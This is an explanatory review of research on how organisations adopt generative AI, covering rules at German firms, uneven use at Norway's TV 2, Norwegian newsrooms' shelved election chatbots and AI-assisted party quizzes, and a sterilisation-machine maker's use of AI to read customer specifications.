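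Letting people use whatever tools they like is also risky. Engels and Scheufen (2026) report in *KI in Unternehmen* that about 61% of German firms in industry and related services now use AI, but half of those rely entirely on free tools. They warn that this can endanger data protection and trade secrets.

Several of GMT's own employees shared these concerns, so developers and officials did not simply hold opposing views. The employees pointed out that suppliers can train their models on what users enter, and that outsiders cannot always tell what happens to the data afterwards.

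Because Neumann and colleagues did not interview compliance staff, they cannot establish whether managers overlooked the effects of their rules on daily work or knew about them and accepted them. For example, a client's contract that a developer had never read might have required a procedure the developer found pointless. The study reports no data leak at any of the three organisations, so we do not know whether the rules prevented one. Comparing the three cannot isolate the effect of the rules either, because a carmaker's software site and a tiny consultancy differ in almost every other way too.

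Some of the same researchers have since looked for rules that teams would accept. In *Operationalizing the EU AI Act in Agile Software Development*, Schrader, Schön and colleagues (2026) drew up 12 rules for software teams and asked 11 practitioners to rate them, then followed up with interviews in October and November 2025. The practitioners had not tried out the rules, but their answers help explain the trouble at GMT.

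Participants did not object to checking AI output. They gave the rule that people should regularly review it a median score of five out of five for clarity, relevance and feasibility. A rule to document where AI had influenced a piece of work scored only three for feasibility, because some teams had no established way to do this and expected a lot of extra effort. Participants wanted to fit the rules into meetings and checklists that their teams already used. One engineering manager said that existing code reviews already covered AI-generated code. In the invented team, a colleague would check the day's snippets as part of each finished change, with no separate emails.

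Schrader and colleagues add that people need training to review AI output properly, and call oversight without competence "ceremonial". Two approvals by email would do little to protect GMT if the reviewers had learned the guideline but not the kinds of mistakes language models make.

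## TV 2 in Norway: uneven use inside one media company

The three German organisations differed so much in size and business that it was hard to isolate the effect of their rules. Units within one company are easier to compare because their staff share an employer and its general policies. *Barriers to GenAI Integration During Large-Scale Agile Transformation* (Moe, Berntzen and colleagues, 2026) examines TV 2, one of Norway's two main broadcasters. TV 2 has about 1,000 employees, split roughly evenly between Bergen and Oslo.

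TV 2 began reorganising before generative AI arrived and was still doing so when employees in technology, editorial, production and support started trying out AI tools, mostly on their own initiative. The company used to be organised around television production, but its technology unit now has five product areas with about 15 teams of five to ten people. Each team looks after a product and makes many of its own decisions. To coordinate the teams, the company appointed product managers and set shared goals with measurable results.

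The researchers interviewed 17 people between January and March 2026, for 45 to 60 minutes each. Five worked in product and technology, five in support functions such as finance and customer service, and seven in editorial or production roles. Several were managers. TV 2 also gave them the results of a staff survey on AI that it had run for its own purposes in October 2025.

### Who used AI in October 2025

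About a quarter of the workforce, 260 people, answered the survey. Of these, 81.9% used AI at work and 37.7% used it daily. Among the users, 58.7% said it was of high or very high value to them. The percentages in the table are from Moe and colleagues, and the numbers of people are calculated from them.

| Unit | Respondents | Used AI | Used it daily | Users who found it of high value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
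| Editorial A | 36 | 91.7% (33) | 55.6% (20) | 63.6% (21) |
| Organisation, communication and legal | 12 | 91.7% (11) | 33.3% (4) | 45.5% (5) |
| Product and technology | 98 | 90.8% (89) | 46.9% (46) | 70.8% (63) |
| Content strategy and publishing | 17 | 82.4% (14) | 23.5% (4) | 64.3% (9) |
| Finance | 14 | 78.6% (11) | 28.6% (4) | 45.5% (5) |
| Production | 48 | 68.8% (33) | 29.2% (14) | 45.5% (15) |
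| Marketing | 18 | 66.7% (12) | 16.7% (3) | 41.7% (5) |
| Editorial B | 17 | 58.8% (10) | 17.6% (3) | 20.0% (2) |
| All respondents | 260 | 81.9% (213) | 37.7% (98) | 58.7% (125) |

Product and technology staff made up 38% of the respondents, probably well above their share of the company, since the 15 product teams have at most 150 members. Without this unit, the share of users falls to 77% and the share of daily users to 32%, and only half of the users report high value. People interested in AI may also have been more willing to answer the survey, so use across the whole company could be lower still.

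AI use was much more common in one editorial unit than in the other. In Editorial A, 33 of 36 respondents used AI, 20 of them daily. In Editorial B, ten of 17 used it, three of them daily, and two of the ten found it of high value. Two more such answers would have doubled the share reporting high value to 40%. The gap in use is harder to dismiss, although we don't know how many people in each unit didn't answer the survey.

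Moe and colleagues report that the difference was attributed to the kind of content each unit makes and to its working culture. They do not say what either unit makes, presumably to protect the participants, so this explanation is hard to judge. The timing may also have played a part, since Norway had held a parliamentary election a month earlier. *The GenAI Catch-22* (2026) follows how TV 2 and three other newsrooms planned to use generative AI in their coverage of it. One interviewee thought that editorial staff were quick to take up AI because they are curious and creative. Editorial B is a reason to doubt that, and a single course for all the journalists would have to serve two very different groups.

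Frequent use and high value did not always go together. In content strategy and publishing, four of 17 people used AI daily, but nine found it highly valuable. Someone who uses AI once a month to get through a very long report may value it more than a colleague who uses it every morning to polish emails.

The survey measures individual use, so it does not show how many of TV 2's processes have AI built into them. At least two might, since some interviewees were responsible for automated subtitling and customer chatbots. Most of the AI use that interviewees described was much more scattered.

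### A software team that stopped experimenting

TV 2 staff pointed the researchers to one software team as a particularly informative example of what can go wrong. The team was mostly backend developers, who write the parts of a system that users don't see. It had written its own guidelines for responsible AI use, but its members still disagreed about what was acceptable.

One developer was enthusiastic and began using AI at every stage of their work. Another was very sceptical and preferred established methods. After a fault in the live software that appeared to involve AI-generated code, the sceptic began to examine the enthusiast's work more closely, and other developers became reluctant to review code they suspected AI had written.

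Software teams normally have a colleague read new code before it goes live, so a developer whose code few colleagues want to read can't easily finish anything. Discussions about AI became more hostile, and people worked together less. The enthusiast, who had informally encouraged the others to experiment, withdrew from the discussions and stopped proposing initiatives. The team had agreed that AI would become important and had listed several small trials worth doing, but it carried out none of them.

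Moe and colleagues see this as a loss of psychological safety, meaning people's confidence that they can admit a mistake or try something new without being humiliated. This interpretation fits the events, but the account of them comes from a single interviewee. The sceptic may have used one fault to settle an old argument, or the code may really have been poor and needed checking. We don't know how serious the fault was, or whether the team's handwritten code caused similar ones.

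A small trial could have helped with this disagreement. The team might have made 20 similar changes, ten with AI and ten without, and compared the time they took and the faults reviewers found. That would not have settled the matter for good, but it would have given the two developers some evidence to discuss in addition to their own judgements.

### Barriers inside teams

Differing beliefs about AI were common at TV 2, well beyond this team. One interviewee said that giving a chatbot a task could suddenly save seven hours. Another had agreed with a colleague that they would both soon be out of a job. Moe and colleagues found that people with strong opinions often had more influence on whether others tried AI than the company's formal guidance did. A unit that relies on one enthusiast therefore loses an important influence on AI use when that person stops talking about it.

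Few teams had agreed when and how to use AI. Employees chose their own tools, developed their own prompts and seldom discussed them. A human resources leader said that the person in charge of the team's work on AI agents was "a bit alone in this". Successful methods usually stayed with the people who had found them. One manager also saw a wide gap between age groups, with some employees using AI and others finding it frightening. Judging how far resistance and skills explain slow adoption would require a comparison across companies.

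Many interviewees lacked time. One had been very impressed by Perplexity, an AI search tool, on a course, but then hardly used it for months because they had to return to their ordinary work. Staff at GMT, the German software firm, complained that training covered only the guideline, whereas this TV 2 employee had seen a useful tool in action and still didn't get into the habit of using it.

Journalists also worried about their professional identity. One editorial employee pointed out that "my name, my signature, and my identity" are attached to a piece even if a robot wrote it. Another insisted that credibility and facts could never be compromised. These concerns are reasonable, because a reporter who publishes an invented fact may damage her own reputation and TV 2's, while a product manager who gets a poor summary loses only a few minutes.

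### Barriers between units

Interviewees across the company were unsure what TV 2 expected of them and wanted clearer guidance, although the company had written rules. Under the first version of its AI guidelines, journalists at TV 2 Nyheter, the news department, must check information from a language model against at least one other source. They must also check AI summaries by hand before publication and involve an editor if they are unsure what the rules allow. In April 2024 TV 2 issued *Retningslinjer for bruk av KI i eksterne produksjoner*, its AI rules for outside producers. These require producers to keep a record of the AI tools they use and to use only closed services for confidential information, meaning services that don't train on what users enter.

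Both documents also say that TV 2 will not, as a rule, publish AI-generated pictures. Neither mentions the case that a head of content development described to Moe and colleagues. A pitch for a popular programme included a picture of a house at the edge of a forest, and the team could not find the place because AI had made it up. Nobody had published the picture, so the rule did not settle whether this use was acceptable, but the people who had looked for the house may well have felt deceived. Clearer wording would help, although no guideline will cover every use that employees think of.

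Units also shared little of their experience with each other. People wanted to hear about failures as well as successes, and one asked for "worst-case examples" instead of more best practice. The stalled software team would be a useful example if its members were willing to talk about it. A leader in a creative department wanted AI champions outside the technology unit who could show people with no coding knowledge what they could do straight away. Distance made this exchange harder. One interviewee described a cultural divide between the company's locations and said that people who mostly know each other from short video calls and chat messages are easily misunderstood.

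Use also varied because TV 2 had deliberately given its teams freedom. One technology employee described the culture as "anything goes". This lets people try things without the kind of approval that GMT required, but 15 teams can end up working in 15 different ways. Common rules are hard to write because the units have different concerns. Editorial staff worry most about credibility and technical operations staff about reliability, while developers want to work faster.

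Some rules restrict this freedom very little. A company can ban everyone from putting confidential material into open services and still let each team choose its own prompts and the tasks it gives to AI. Decisions are harder when work passes between units. If an editorial team summarises interviews with AI and a production team turns the summary into captions, both need to know who has checked the summary.

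Interviewees also noticed that AI competed with the reorganisation for attention and resources. Some worried that the company could not keep both going at once.

### Old tensions or new ones?

Moe and colleagues conclude that generative AI became entangled with existing tensions at TV 2 and may have intensified them, but did not create new organisational challenges.

*Emerging Tensions In Cross-Departmental Collaboration During Digital Transformation In The Media Sector* (Berntzen, Moe and colleagues, 2026) examined the reorganisation before AI use became widespread. It found tensions over departments' different working cultures, unclear roles, and an imbalance in who made decisions and set priorities. The different cultures clearly reappear in the later study, and the trouble over priorities reappears less clearly, in the complaint that AI and the reorganisation compete for attention. Unclear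 roles are not among the barriers to AI that Moe and colleagues list. The claim that the tensions predate widespread AI use is therefore better supported for some of them than for others.

It is much harder to show that AI made disagreements between units worse. Suppose three of the 15 product teams argued with other units about their tools in 2023, and eight did so in 2026. AI might be the reason, but the reorganisation had also given teams more to decide, which alone could have led to more arguments. To tell whether AI contributed, researchers would have to follow teams with heavy and light AI use over the same period.

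The main obstacle to doing this is that Moe and colleagues interviewed people only after AI had spread, and the survey also covers a single point in time. Having only one company is less of an obstacle, because they could do this within TV 2. They are suitably cautious in writing that AI "may intensify" existing challenges.

Whether a tension counts as new depends partly on how broadly we describe it. The researchers drew their themes from the interviews, then interpreted them using tensions already known from research on large agile organisations. One of these, autonomy versus alignment, covers almost any disagreement between a team and the rest of its company. Part of the software team's trouble looks less familiar when described more specifically. Developers have long distrusted careless colleagues, but they could generally assume that a colleague had written the code and could explain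 it. Some developers on this team were reluctant to review code because they suspected that AI had written it instead.

Employees at TV 2 were interested in AI, had the tools and were free to experiment. Most of those who answered the survey used the tools, but this was not enough to produce shared ways of working.

### The same gap in other newsrooms

TV 2's move to autonomous teams may have made it harder to coordinate the use of generative AI, but it cannot be the only reason coordination was lacking, because a study of hierarchical newsrooms found the same problem. For *Can GenAI Move from Individual Use to Collaborative Work?*, Xiao, Hu and colleagues (2025) interviewed 27 journalists, editors and managers at regional news organisations in China, where editors and managers answered for what juniors wrote. None of the interviewees described a move to autonomous teams, yet the researchers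 found that individual use was widespread in 2025 and that teams did not coordinate it.

Secrecy was a bigger problem in China. Journalists mostly used public chatbots such as DeepSeek and Qwen for text, and many kept quiet about it. One felt as if she had "cheated on an exam" when AI wrote her first draft, even though she revised it afterwards. Another expected his editor to think he wasn't taking the job seriously. Editors could not tell which drafts contained AI text, so one checked every doubtful draft as if it did, and some of the time journalists saved became extra work for the editor. In TV 2's software team, the sceptic was suspicious of the enthusiast's work and checked it more closely, while other developers became reluctant to review it.

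Managers at the Chinese newsrooms had reasons to leave the rules vague. One explained that as long as use was personal and unofficial, the individual journalist was responsible for any mistake, whereas under an official policy the journalist could say he had followed it. Seven editors also feared that formal rules would look like an endorsement of automated writing. Vague rules suit the organisation better than its junior staff, and one journalist accused newsrooms of shifting the risk onto individuals. Moe and colleagues do not report such motives at TV 2, where interviewees connected the lack of direction with a culture of independence.

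The Chinese organisations invested mainly in their own AI systems, partly to show the government that they were making progress. A manager said one prominent newsroom asked its journalists for ten of their best articles to train such a system. The journalists feared losing control of their work and being replaced by a machine that wrote in their style, so hardly any of them sent the articles.

Xiao and colleagues recruited participants through personal contacts and referrals, and all 27 used generative AI at least several times a week, so journalists who avoid it may be underrepresented. Political oversight also makes mistakes more dangerous for the participants than for journalists in Norway, which probably strengthens their wish to keep their AI use private.

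Some Norwegian media companies had already got further with shared tools. For *Kunstig intelligens som medspiller i kunnskapsarbeid*, a study of AI as a support in knowledge work, Bjørgum, Kenny and colleagues interviewed 11 people in leading roles at three newspaper groups in March 2025. Two had built internal platforms, which they called sandboxes, where staff could chat with a language model or get suggestions for headlines and summaries without losing control of company data. One manager said weekly users had grown from 150–200 to about 600 within a year.

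The groups then moved the most popular functions into the software journalists write in. One group had eight users from different newspapers test new tools before developers took them further. An AI assistant could also take over much of the "buddy reading" that colleagues traditionally do before publication, by catching grammatical errors and suggesting explanations of difficult words. In these groups, AI was closer to being built into a process than in anything the TV 2 interviewees described in their own work. But the people praising the tools were largely those responsible for introducing them, and the researchers did not interview ordinary journalists. A colleague who reads a draft may also notice that the story is unfair, which checking the grammar won't reveal.

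Some individual choices remain hidden even when staff share a platform. For *How Generative AI Redefines Personalization and Diversity in the Newsroom* (2026), Yu, Chi and colleagues interviewed 16 media professionals in Germany, China and Malaysia in 2026. Journalists adapted general AI tools to their own work by choosing particular prompts and materials, and these choices affected which sources and viewpoints the tools offered them. The interviewees mostly saw gaps as technical faults that better prompts or models would fix. Yu and colleagues think the gaps also affect the variety of voices in the news, and that an editor who approves only the finished article can't see them.

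TV 2 Nyheter requires reporters to check every statement against a second source, but this doesn't necessarily reveal what an AI assistant has left out. For example, if a reporter asks for experts on the closure of a rural maternity ward, the assistant might suggest five people from the capital and omit the local midwife. The reporter could check every statement, and her editor could find no errors, without either of them noticing the omission.

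## Four Norwegian newsrooms: plans and results in the 2025 election

TV 2 was also one of four Norwegian newsrooms studied in *The GenAI Catch-22*, published in August 2026. The others were NRK, the state-funded public broadcaster, and VG and Dagbladet, the country's two largest tabloids. Mari Reisjå and Anders Sundnes Løvlie followed the newsrooms' coverage of the 2025 parliamentary election and compared what they planned to do with generative AI with what they did. The newsrooms carried out almost none of their plans for public-facing uses of AI, while journalists used it more in their own work.

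An audience-facing service, such as a chatbot on a news site, gives readers answers that no journalist has seen. An internal tool gives its output to a journalist, who can correct or discard it.

### Nine people over ten months

Reisjå and Løvlie held 13 interviews between January and November 2025. They spoke to each newsroom's AI manager twice, first in January or early February and again in October, after the election on 8 September. They also interviewed five journalists once each. To let the managers speak freely, they promised to keep the plans secret until the election was over. They recorded the plans in advance, so the comparison does not depend on how accurately the managers remembered them nine months later.

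The researchers chose an election because newsrooms are especially careful during a campaign, so mistakes that get through then probably get through in ordinary weeks too. This reasoning is incomplete, because a campaign also brings unusual jobs, and people make more mistakes at jobs they have never done before.

Reisjå was on study leave from her job as a journalist at NRK and had previously worked for VG. Her contacts helped her find interviewees and understand how they worked, but she may also have been inclined to see things their way. The NRK manager she interviewed was not her direct manager. Løvlie, who had no connection to any of the interviewees, examined the analysis critically.

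### What the newsrooms planned

In early 2025 all four managers took it for granted that generative AI would play a large part in their election coverage. VG went furthest, requiring its journalists to run every new idea through an AI service before discussing it with a colleague. The paper also regularly measured the share of its journalists using AI at the same time, which reached a record 60% during the election, against a target of 80%.

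Competition was part of the reason. Dagbladet's manager thought an election chatbot was necessary because he assumed everyone else would have one. VG's manager said the paper had to explore AI so as not to be "shot or eaten" by others.

The managers also had some success to build on. For the US presidential election in November 2024, VG had offered a text chatbot that answered around 100,000 questions. TV 2 created KI-Kjetil, a video avatar of its news anchor Kjetil H. Dale, which answered around 70,000. Reuters Institute's *Norway* (2025), however, puts KI-Kjetil's total at "over 10,000". It reports that 0.04% of the answers were wrong, which would be four in 10,000 or 28 in 70,000. TV 2 published a log of the mistakes.

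The table sets the main plans for the Norwegian election beside what became of them.

| Plan | Newsroom | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot to answer voters' questions, possibly in place of the usual party quiz | TV 2, VG, Dagbladet | Shelved in spring and summer 2025 |
| Party quiz that users could adapt to their own interests | NRK | Shelved in spring and summer 2025 |
| Live fact-checking of debates for viewers | NRK, TV 2 | NRK tried to turn it into an aid for presenters, which also failed; TV 2 gave up |
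| Search for misleading narratives and foreign influence on TikTok | NRK | Carried out on a smaller scale |

### Why the public services failed

The chatbots were not accurate enough. VG's manager suspected that this was because 22 parties were standing in Norway, far more than in the United States. Suppose a chatbot describes any one position correctly 99% of the time, and its mistakes are independent. An answer about two candidates' positions on the wealth tax would be entirely correct 98% of the time, but an answer covering all 22 parties would be entirely correct only about 80% of the time. Readers also asked more detailed questions about their own country's politics, and the newsrooms were less willing to accept mistakes on that subject.

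The second reason was that readers showed little interest. In NRK's tests, people preferred choosing political topics from a list to describing their interests in their own words. TV 2's manager similarly said that a chatbot demands more of users than information an editor has already selected.

This is harder to reconcile with the popularity of the chatbots for the US election. The Swedish tabloid Aftonbladet had even better results. In *Aftonbladet's Election Buddies chatbots made political news more accessible*, published by the news media trade association INMA, Aftonbladet reports that its chatbot for the 2024 European election answered 150,000 questions in a few weeks, and that its successor answered more than 600,000 on the day of the US election alone. Aftonbladet limited the chatbots to a database of its own journalism, placed them inside articles and offered ready-made questions,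 because it doubted that an invitation to ask anything about politics would have worked as well.

None of these chatbots had to help people choose a party in their own national election. In Norway a chatbot would have competed with the familiar quiz, which only requires clicking. A lack of interest in a chatbot for choosing a party may therefore be weak evidence about interest in news chatbots in general.

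VG launched a general chatbot, HeiVG, in spring 2025, separately from its election coverage. The paper described it as a "non-editorial service", which suggests that it could not fully vouch for the answers. HeiVG attracted fewer users than VG had hoped, and the paper removed it in March 2026. Yet Aftonbladet, which belongs to the same media group, told the journalist Ulrike Langer in February 2026 that its own general chatbot handled around 50,000 questions a day. Aftonbladet had launched the chatbot without deciding how to measure success and had no data on whether people who logged in to use it went on to buy subscriptions, so it could not show what the service was worth to the paper.

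The live fact-checking failed for a different reason. NRK's manager estimated that a debate contains perhaps 300 claims, of which three are worth checking, and the system could not identify those three. A journalist knows at once that viewers will care more about a claim that hospital waiting times have doubled than about the year a politician's party was founded. A system that wrongly flagged just one in 20 of the other 297 claims would send the presenter about 15 useless alerts along with the three useful ones during a live broadcast. NRK has since worked on teaching the technology what it calls "fact-check worthiness".

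The manager of NRK's TikTok project explained that staff could not review 10,000 AI-generated fact checks by hand, just as they could not watch the 10,000 videos. Reviewing the fact checks at two minutes each would have taken more than 330 hours. NRK settled for analysing videos by parliamentary candidates and finding out who attracted the most engagement.

After the election, the managers were surprised and relieved that their competitors had not used AI much either. Dagbladet's manager, who in January had called the election an important opportunity to learn, now said the paper had been afraid of services that would "trifle with democracy".

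Some of the reasons for the failures will outlast others. The newsrooms tested 2025 systems, and newer ones may well describe 22 parties accurately enough. But a better model does not make readers want to type questions or give journalists more time for checking.

Personalised news still had an accuracy problem in 2026. Yu and colleagues had language models rewrite 12 articles for five types of reader. The versions kept each article's main idea but only about 75% of the information the researchers had marked as essential, and explicit instructions to preserve the meaning raised that share by only about five percentage points. An editor could find such gaps in one version, but a manager the researchers interviewed pointed out that nobody can read a thousand versions.

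### How journalists made the party quizzes

Party quizzes, in which voters answer questions about political issues and see which parties agree with them most, are an important part of Norwegian election coverage. The three newsrooms that gave figures counted about six million completed quizzes. Since 3.2 million people voted in the election, many people must have taken more than one quiz.

When the plans for chatbots failed, all four newsrooms went back to quizzes much like those of earlier years, but for the first time journalists used generative AI to make them.

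| Newsroom | AI tools | What the quiz makers used them for | Completed quizzes |
|---|---|---|---|
| NRK | NRK-GPT, an internal system | Searching party programmes, translating their own text, shortening a guide to the parties | 2.9 million |
| VG | ChatGPT | Ideas for the design and questions, simpler language for young readers | 2.2 million |
| TV 2 | Valgvenn, an internal system, and Google's NotebookLM | Searching party programmes, summaries that the journalist then rewrote | 918,000 |
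| Dagbladet | Claude and ChatGPT | Finding missing topics, searching party programmes, summaries, placing parties on a scale | Not disclosed |

Some of these tasks affect the quiz result more than others. Using AI to make a question easier to read does not change the parties' positions. At Dagbladet, AI also helped place the parties on the scale behind the quiz, and a wrong placement could change which party a reader matches. The journalist there put his questions to two AI systems and checked the facts wherever their answers differed. This catches many errors, but not those that both systems make.

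TV 2 gave the job to a student intern who had political experience but little in journalism. As she understood it, the experienced political journalists had other priorities. She had learned how to assess AI output critically. She liked NotebookLM best because it showed where in a party programme an answer came from. She asked follow-up questions when an answer looked wrong, but did not always check answers that looked right. Four or five errors ended up in the quiz. She would have preferred to do the work by hand if there had been time.

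The intern could not have noticed one problem just by being more careful. The AI had written a question with the phrase "working capital", which sounds like a neutral accounting term. An economics journalist who saw a draft explained that opponents of Norway's wealth tax use the phrase as an argument, so the intern took it out.

The broadcaster NRK decided early to include more parties and questions in its election quiz because it expected AI to do much of the work. The journalist in charge, the most experienced quiz maker in the study, found errors in the output, some of them serious. Correcting them took him longer than doing the tasks himself, so he stopped using the tool and was left with "an insane amount of work".

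The two journalists used different tools for quizzes of different sizes, so comparing them doesn't show whether experts are better than beginners at spotting AI's mistakes. Nobody counted the errors in earlier quizzes made without AI, and an intern working by hand under the same time pressure might have made just as many. The NRK journalist's experience does show that a newsroom takes a risk when it enlarges a project before testing whether AI can do its share of the work.

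The time savings were more convincing elsewhere. A tool at Dagbladet turns a story from another outlet into a draft within seconds, and a reporter then corrects and publishes it. The manager described people writing three such stories in an evening alongside more important work, and Dagbladet's quiz maker agreed that he now had more time for his own projects. Internal use of AI at VG also outlasted HeiVG. In an April article on OpenAI's website, VG (2026) described more than 30 internal AI tools. About half the newsroom used one of them, the Buddy Reader, in a typical week to improve drafts before publication. VG had little reason to discuss unused tools on its supplier's website, but it also gave a more modest figure of about 400 queries a week.

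### Fewer labels

At the start of 2025, all four newsrooms had rules that required clear labels on content made with AI. In the months before the election, the labelling became less clear and less consistent. VG replaced its rule that AI-generated content "must be labelled clearly" with a promise to explain in an understandable way how AI is part of its journalism. Dagbladet dropped its labels about six months before the October interview. By the campaign, both papers had a link to general information about AI at the bottom of every article. NRK and TV 2 had public guidelines, but readers had to search for them. None of the four quizzes had an AI label.

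The managers said AI was now involved in so many steps that labelling each use had become too complicated. VG's manager added that the paper does not announce its use of Microsoft Excel either. The comparison works for a tool that corrects commas, but less well for one that suggests questions for a political quiz, because that tool, unlike Excel, may word a question about a tax dispute in the language of one side.

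Rules for pictures are easier to write because someone can see which parts the AI made. An undated version of NRK's guidelines bans AI pictures that look like photographs and requires captions to identify AI-made illustrations.

Labels can also put readers off. NRK's manager had noticed that readers tended to become sceptical when they learned that AI had been involved, and he was unsure what to do about it. Aftonbladet's deputy publisher told Langer that readers accepted AI summaries and text read aloud, but complained about articles with a footnote saying that AI had written part of them. Yet Fast Company Middle East cites a Trusting News study in which 94% of respondents wanted to be told when AI had written content. People may want a label and still think less of the article that carries it, which gives a newsroom a reason to leave it off.

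TV 2's intern thought clearer labels would strengthen trust in the long run, because people lose confidence when they cannot tell what is AI. However, a later edition of Reuters Institute's *Norway* reports that trust in both VG and Dagbladet has risen substantially in recent years. This does not settle whether unclear labels harm trust, because readers cannot react to AI use they don't know about.

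The BBC, by contrast, now puts a hexagon symbol and the words "How we used AI" at the top of content, according to *As AI reshapes newsrooms, leading media outlets are charting different paths* (2026). Unlike a general link, which gives the same information under every story, a label like this can tell readers whether AI translated an article or wrote it.

The AI Act's labelling rule did not apply until almost a year after the election. Norway is not an EU member, and in September 2025 it was still consulting on its own AI law. The journalists' union, Norsk Journalistlag, argued in its response, *Horing* (2025), that edited media already had strict obligations. It quoted a ruling by the Norwegian press complaints body that AI content comes under the same editorial responsibility as any other content. This makes clear who must answer for a mistake, but it does not show readers that AI was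 involved.

Media and Journalism Research Center's *AI transparency in European news media* (2026) explains that the EU rule's exception for reviewed text requires the reviewer to examine the substance and have "relevant knowledge" of it. Correcting the spelling is not enough. At TV 2, the economics journalist and the intern both read the question about working capital, but only the journalist had that knowledge.

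### The argument about lost expertise

The managers relied heavily on such knowledge. All four newsrooms required a person to approve AI-generated content, with any exceptions clearly marked, and managers trusted their journalists to notice problems in it. Reisjå and Løvlie call this a Catch-22, because newsrooms need expert journalists to check AI, but fewer journalists may become or remain experts if newsrooms hand more and more work to AI.

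They base the argument on the phrase that the economics journalist caught. To catch it, the journalist needed time to read the draft. Newsrooms introduce AI largely to save time, and if managers respond by asking fewer people to produce more stories, journalists will have less time to read colleagues' work. INMA's *730% Above Median* describes a VG journalist who used AI to produce five subscription articles in one day, which would normally take several days or several people. The article stresses that humans still did the verification, but if many journalists worked at that pace, their editors would have several times as much to read.

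The intern also had to trust that her colleague was relying on real knowledge. Dagbladet's quiz maker did not know whether the colleagues who checked his quiz had used AI. If they had asked the same system that helped him write it, the system might have repeated its mistake, which would have looked like confirmation.

Finally, TV 2 needed someone on staff who understood the politics of the wealth tax. Reisjå and Løvlie draw on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation", which pointed out that people who leave a task to a machine lose the skills they need when the machine fails. Reading 20 party programmes from cover to cover helps a reporter sense when an answer sounds wrong, and a reporter who only searches them with AI may never develop that sense.

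The researchers documented several parts of this argument: newsrooms relied on human review, inexperienced people made three of the quizzes, errors got through, and colleagues knew little about each other's AI use. The loss of skill, however, is a prediction. The researchers did not measure anyone's skills, and ten months was a short time to see them fade. The intern's errors are not evidence of lost skill either, because she lacked knowledge of economic policy before she used AI.

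They also believe that AI led newsrooms to assign the making of the quizzes to people who might not otherwise have got the job. This is plausible, since neither the intern nor the quiz makers at VG and Dagbladet had made one before. But the intern attributed her assignment to the shortage of experienced staff, and newsrooms gave beginners difficult jobs long before AI. Job cuts could also reduce expertise, whether or not newsrooms use AI. NRK announced in early 2026 that it would cut 150 full-time posts, according to the Reuters Institute.

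A newsroom could test the prediction fairly cheaply by inserting ten errors into articles about tax policy, counting how many its political reporters find, and repeating this every year with new articles. If reporters who used AI heavily found eight errors in the first year and five in the third, while colleagues who used it little still found eight, the argument would be much stronger.

Better AI would not necessarily remove the problem. A model that made one error where the 2025 tools made five would have spared TV 2 some embarrassment. But it would also give an intern fewer reasons to ask follow-up questions, so she might be more likely to miss the remaining error.

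### "Controlled change" in Dutch newsrooms

Dodds, Yeung and colleagues (2025) gave a more reassuring account in *On Controlled Change*, published in a journal in 2026. They interviewed 13 editors, journalists and managers at Dutch news organisations and concluded that journalists were setting the terms on which they would use AI and keeping their professional authority, rather than simply accepting or resisting the technology. The phrase "controlled change" came from an editor-in-chief who expected AI to support journalism, not replace it.

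Journalists kept control in three ways, according to Dodds and colleagues. They wrote guidelines that they expected to revise, and one editor called his newsroom's guidelines a "living document". They tried out tools together before relying on them, and one newsroom gave its IT department a wish list and held evening sessions on writing prompts. They also considered what the tools could not do, such as talk to sources or judge whether a document was truthful. In this account, journalists become supervisors of AI and remain experts.

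Much of what happened in Norway fits this description. The newsrooms tested their chatbots and fact-checkers, found them too weak and withdrew them, even though the managers had been enthusiastic and feared their competitors. NRK's quiz maker did the same with his tool. Reisjå and Løvlie accept that in these cases professional standards came before innovation.

The Dutch interviews are limited evidence against the argument about lost expertise because they took place between May and August 2023, when newsrooms were still experimenting and few people could have become dependent on the tools. They lasted 34 minutes on average and recorded what people said they did and intended to do. Some interviewees also worried about losing expertise. One technology journalist warned that once people hand their creativity to an AI system, it is very difficult to go back.

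The two studies also describe different stages of AI use. Managers deciding whether to launch a chatbot can keep control more easily than someone finishing a quiz before an election, because they can test the chatbot for months and cancel it. TV 2's intern had guidelines, training and a tool that showed its sources, but she still needed an economics journalist to tell her that "working capital" was a political phrase.

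## Manufacturers: how uses change over time

The Norwegian newsrooms gave up most of the services they had planned for the public, while their journalists found more uses for generative AI in their own work. SterTech, a medium-sized European company that makes sterilisation machines for hospitals and drug manufacturers, had a similar gap between what it planned for customers and how its employees used the technology. Amarilli (2025), in *How GenAI Use Cases Emerge and Evolve in Organizations*, followed the company's use of generative AI from October 2023 to March 2025.

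The study covers pre-sales, the work SterTech does before a customer places an order. The company adapts its machines to each order, and a customer's technical specification is often hundreds of pages long. Amarilli held ten interviews with seven people, two of whom worked for the AI supplier, and read process documents and meeting notes.

### From reading specifications to discussing them

SterTech planned its first use of generative AI to solve a known problem. Staff reviewed specifications by hand, and the pre-sales manager said they could spend three or four days on one before finding, in the last paragraph, a requirement the company could not meet. The new system extracted the main technical requirements and flagged possible compliance problems and orders that SterTech could not fulfil.

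The manager said the work became dramatically faster. Amarilli checked such claims against internal reports but gives no times, and does not say how often the system missed a requirement. Suppose SterTech received 100 specifications a year, 20 of them with an impossible requirement that took three and a half days to find. Finding all 20 would take 70 working days, and a system that caught 18 of them immediately would save 63. If it also wrongly flagged two of the other 80 specifications, an employee could read the flagged passages and correct the mistake within minutes. But she would still have to read the specifications in full to find the two impossible requirements the system missed.

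The second use was unplanned. Employees took the system's summaries into discussions between engineering, sales and compliance, departments that had often worked separately. The IT manager said SterTech had first thought of the system as a way to extract data, but it had become a "knowledge hub". A product manager said it "stimulates questions we wouldn't have thought to ask".

Managers also had two ideas for customer tools. One was a portal where customers could upload a specification and find out whether SterTech was a good match. The other was a platform where hospitals and SterTech would work out a specification together, with suggestions based on past bids. Both were still ideas when the study ended.

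Amarilli presents the two uses and the two ideas as four successive phases but does not date them. The sales manager, who described the portal, appears in the list of interviews only once, in January 2024. The product manager and the IT manager were interviewed that October and December. Managers may therefore have had the portal in mind almost from the start, before employees' experiments could have inspired it. However, the list may be incomplete, because the study also quotes a sales director and a business manager who are not on it.

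Amarilli reports no use that SterTech tried and then dropped. Eighteen months of experiments without a failure would be unusual. Most of the interviewees were managing the project or supplying the system, so they may have had little reason to mention failures.

### Four kinds of use

Amarilli sorts the uses by whether the process is structured or emergent and whether the users are internal (employees) or external (customers). A structured process follows known steps, while in an emergent process people have to use their judgement to work out what to do as they go.

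| | Structured process | Emergent process |
|---|---|---|
| **Internal users** | Extracting requirements from specifications (in use) | Discussing a bid across departments with the help of summaries (in use) |
| **External users** | Portal that checks a customer's specification (idea) | Platform for working out a specification with a customer (idea) |

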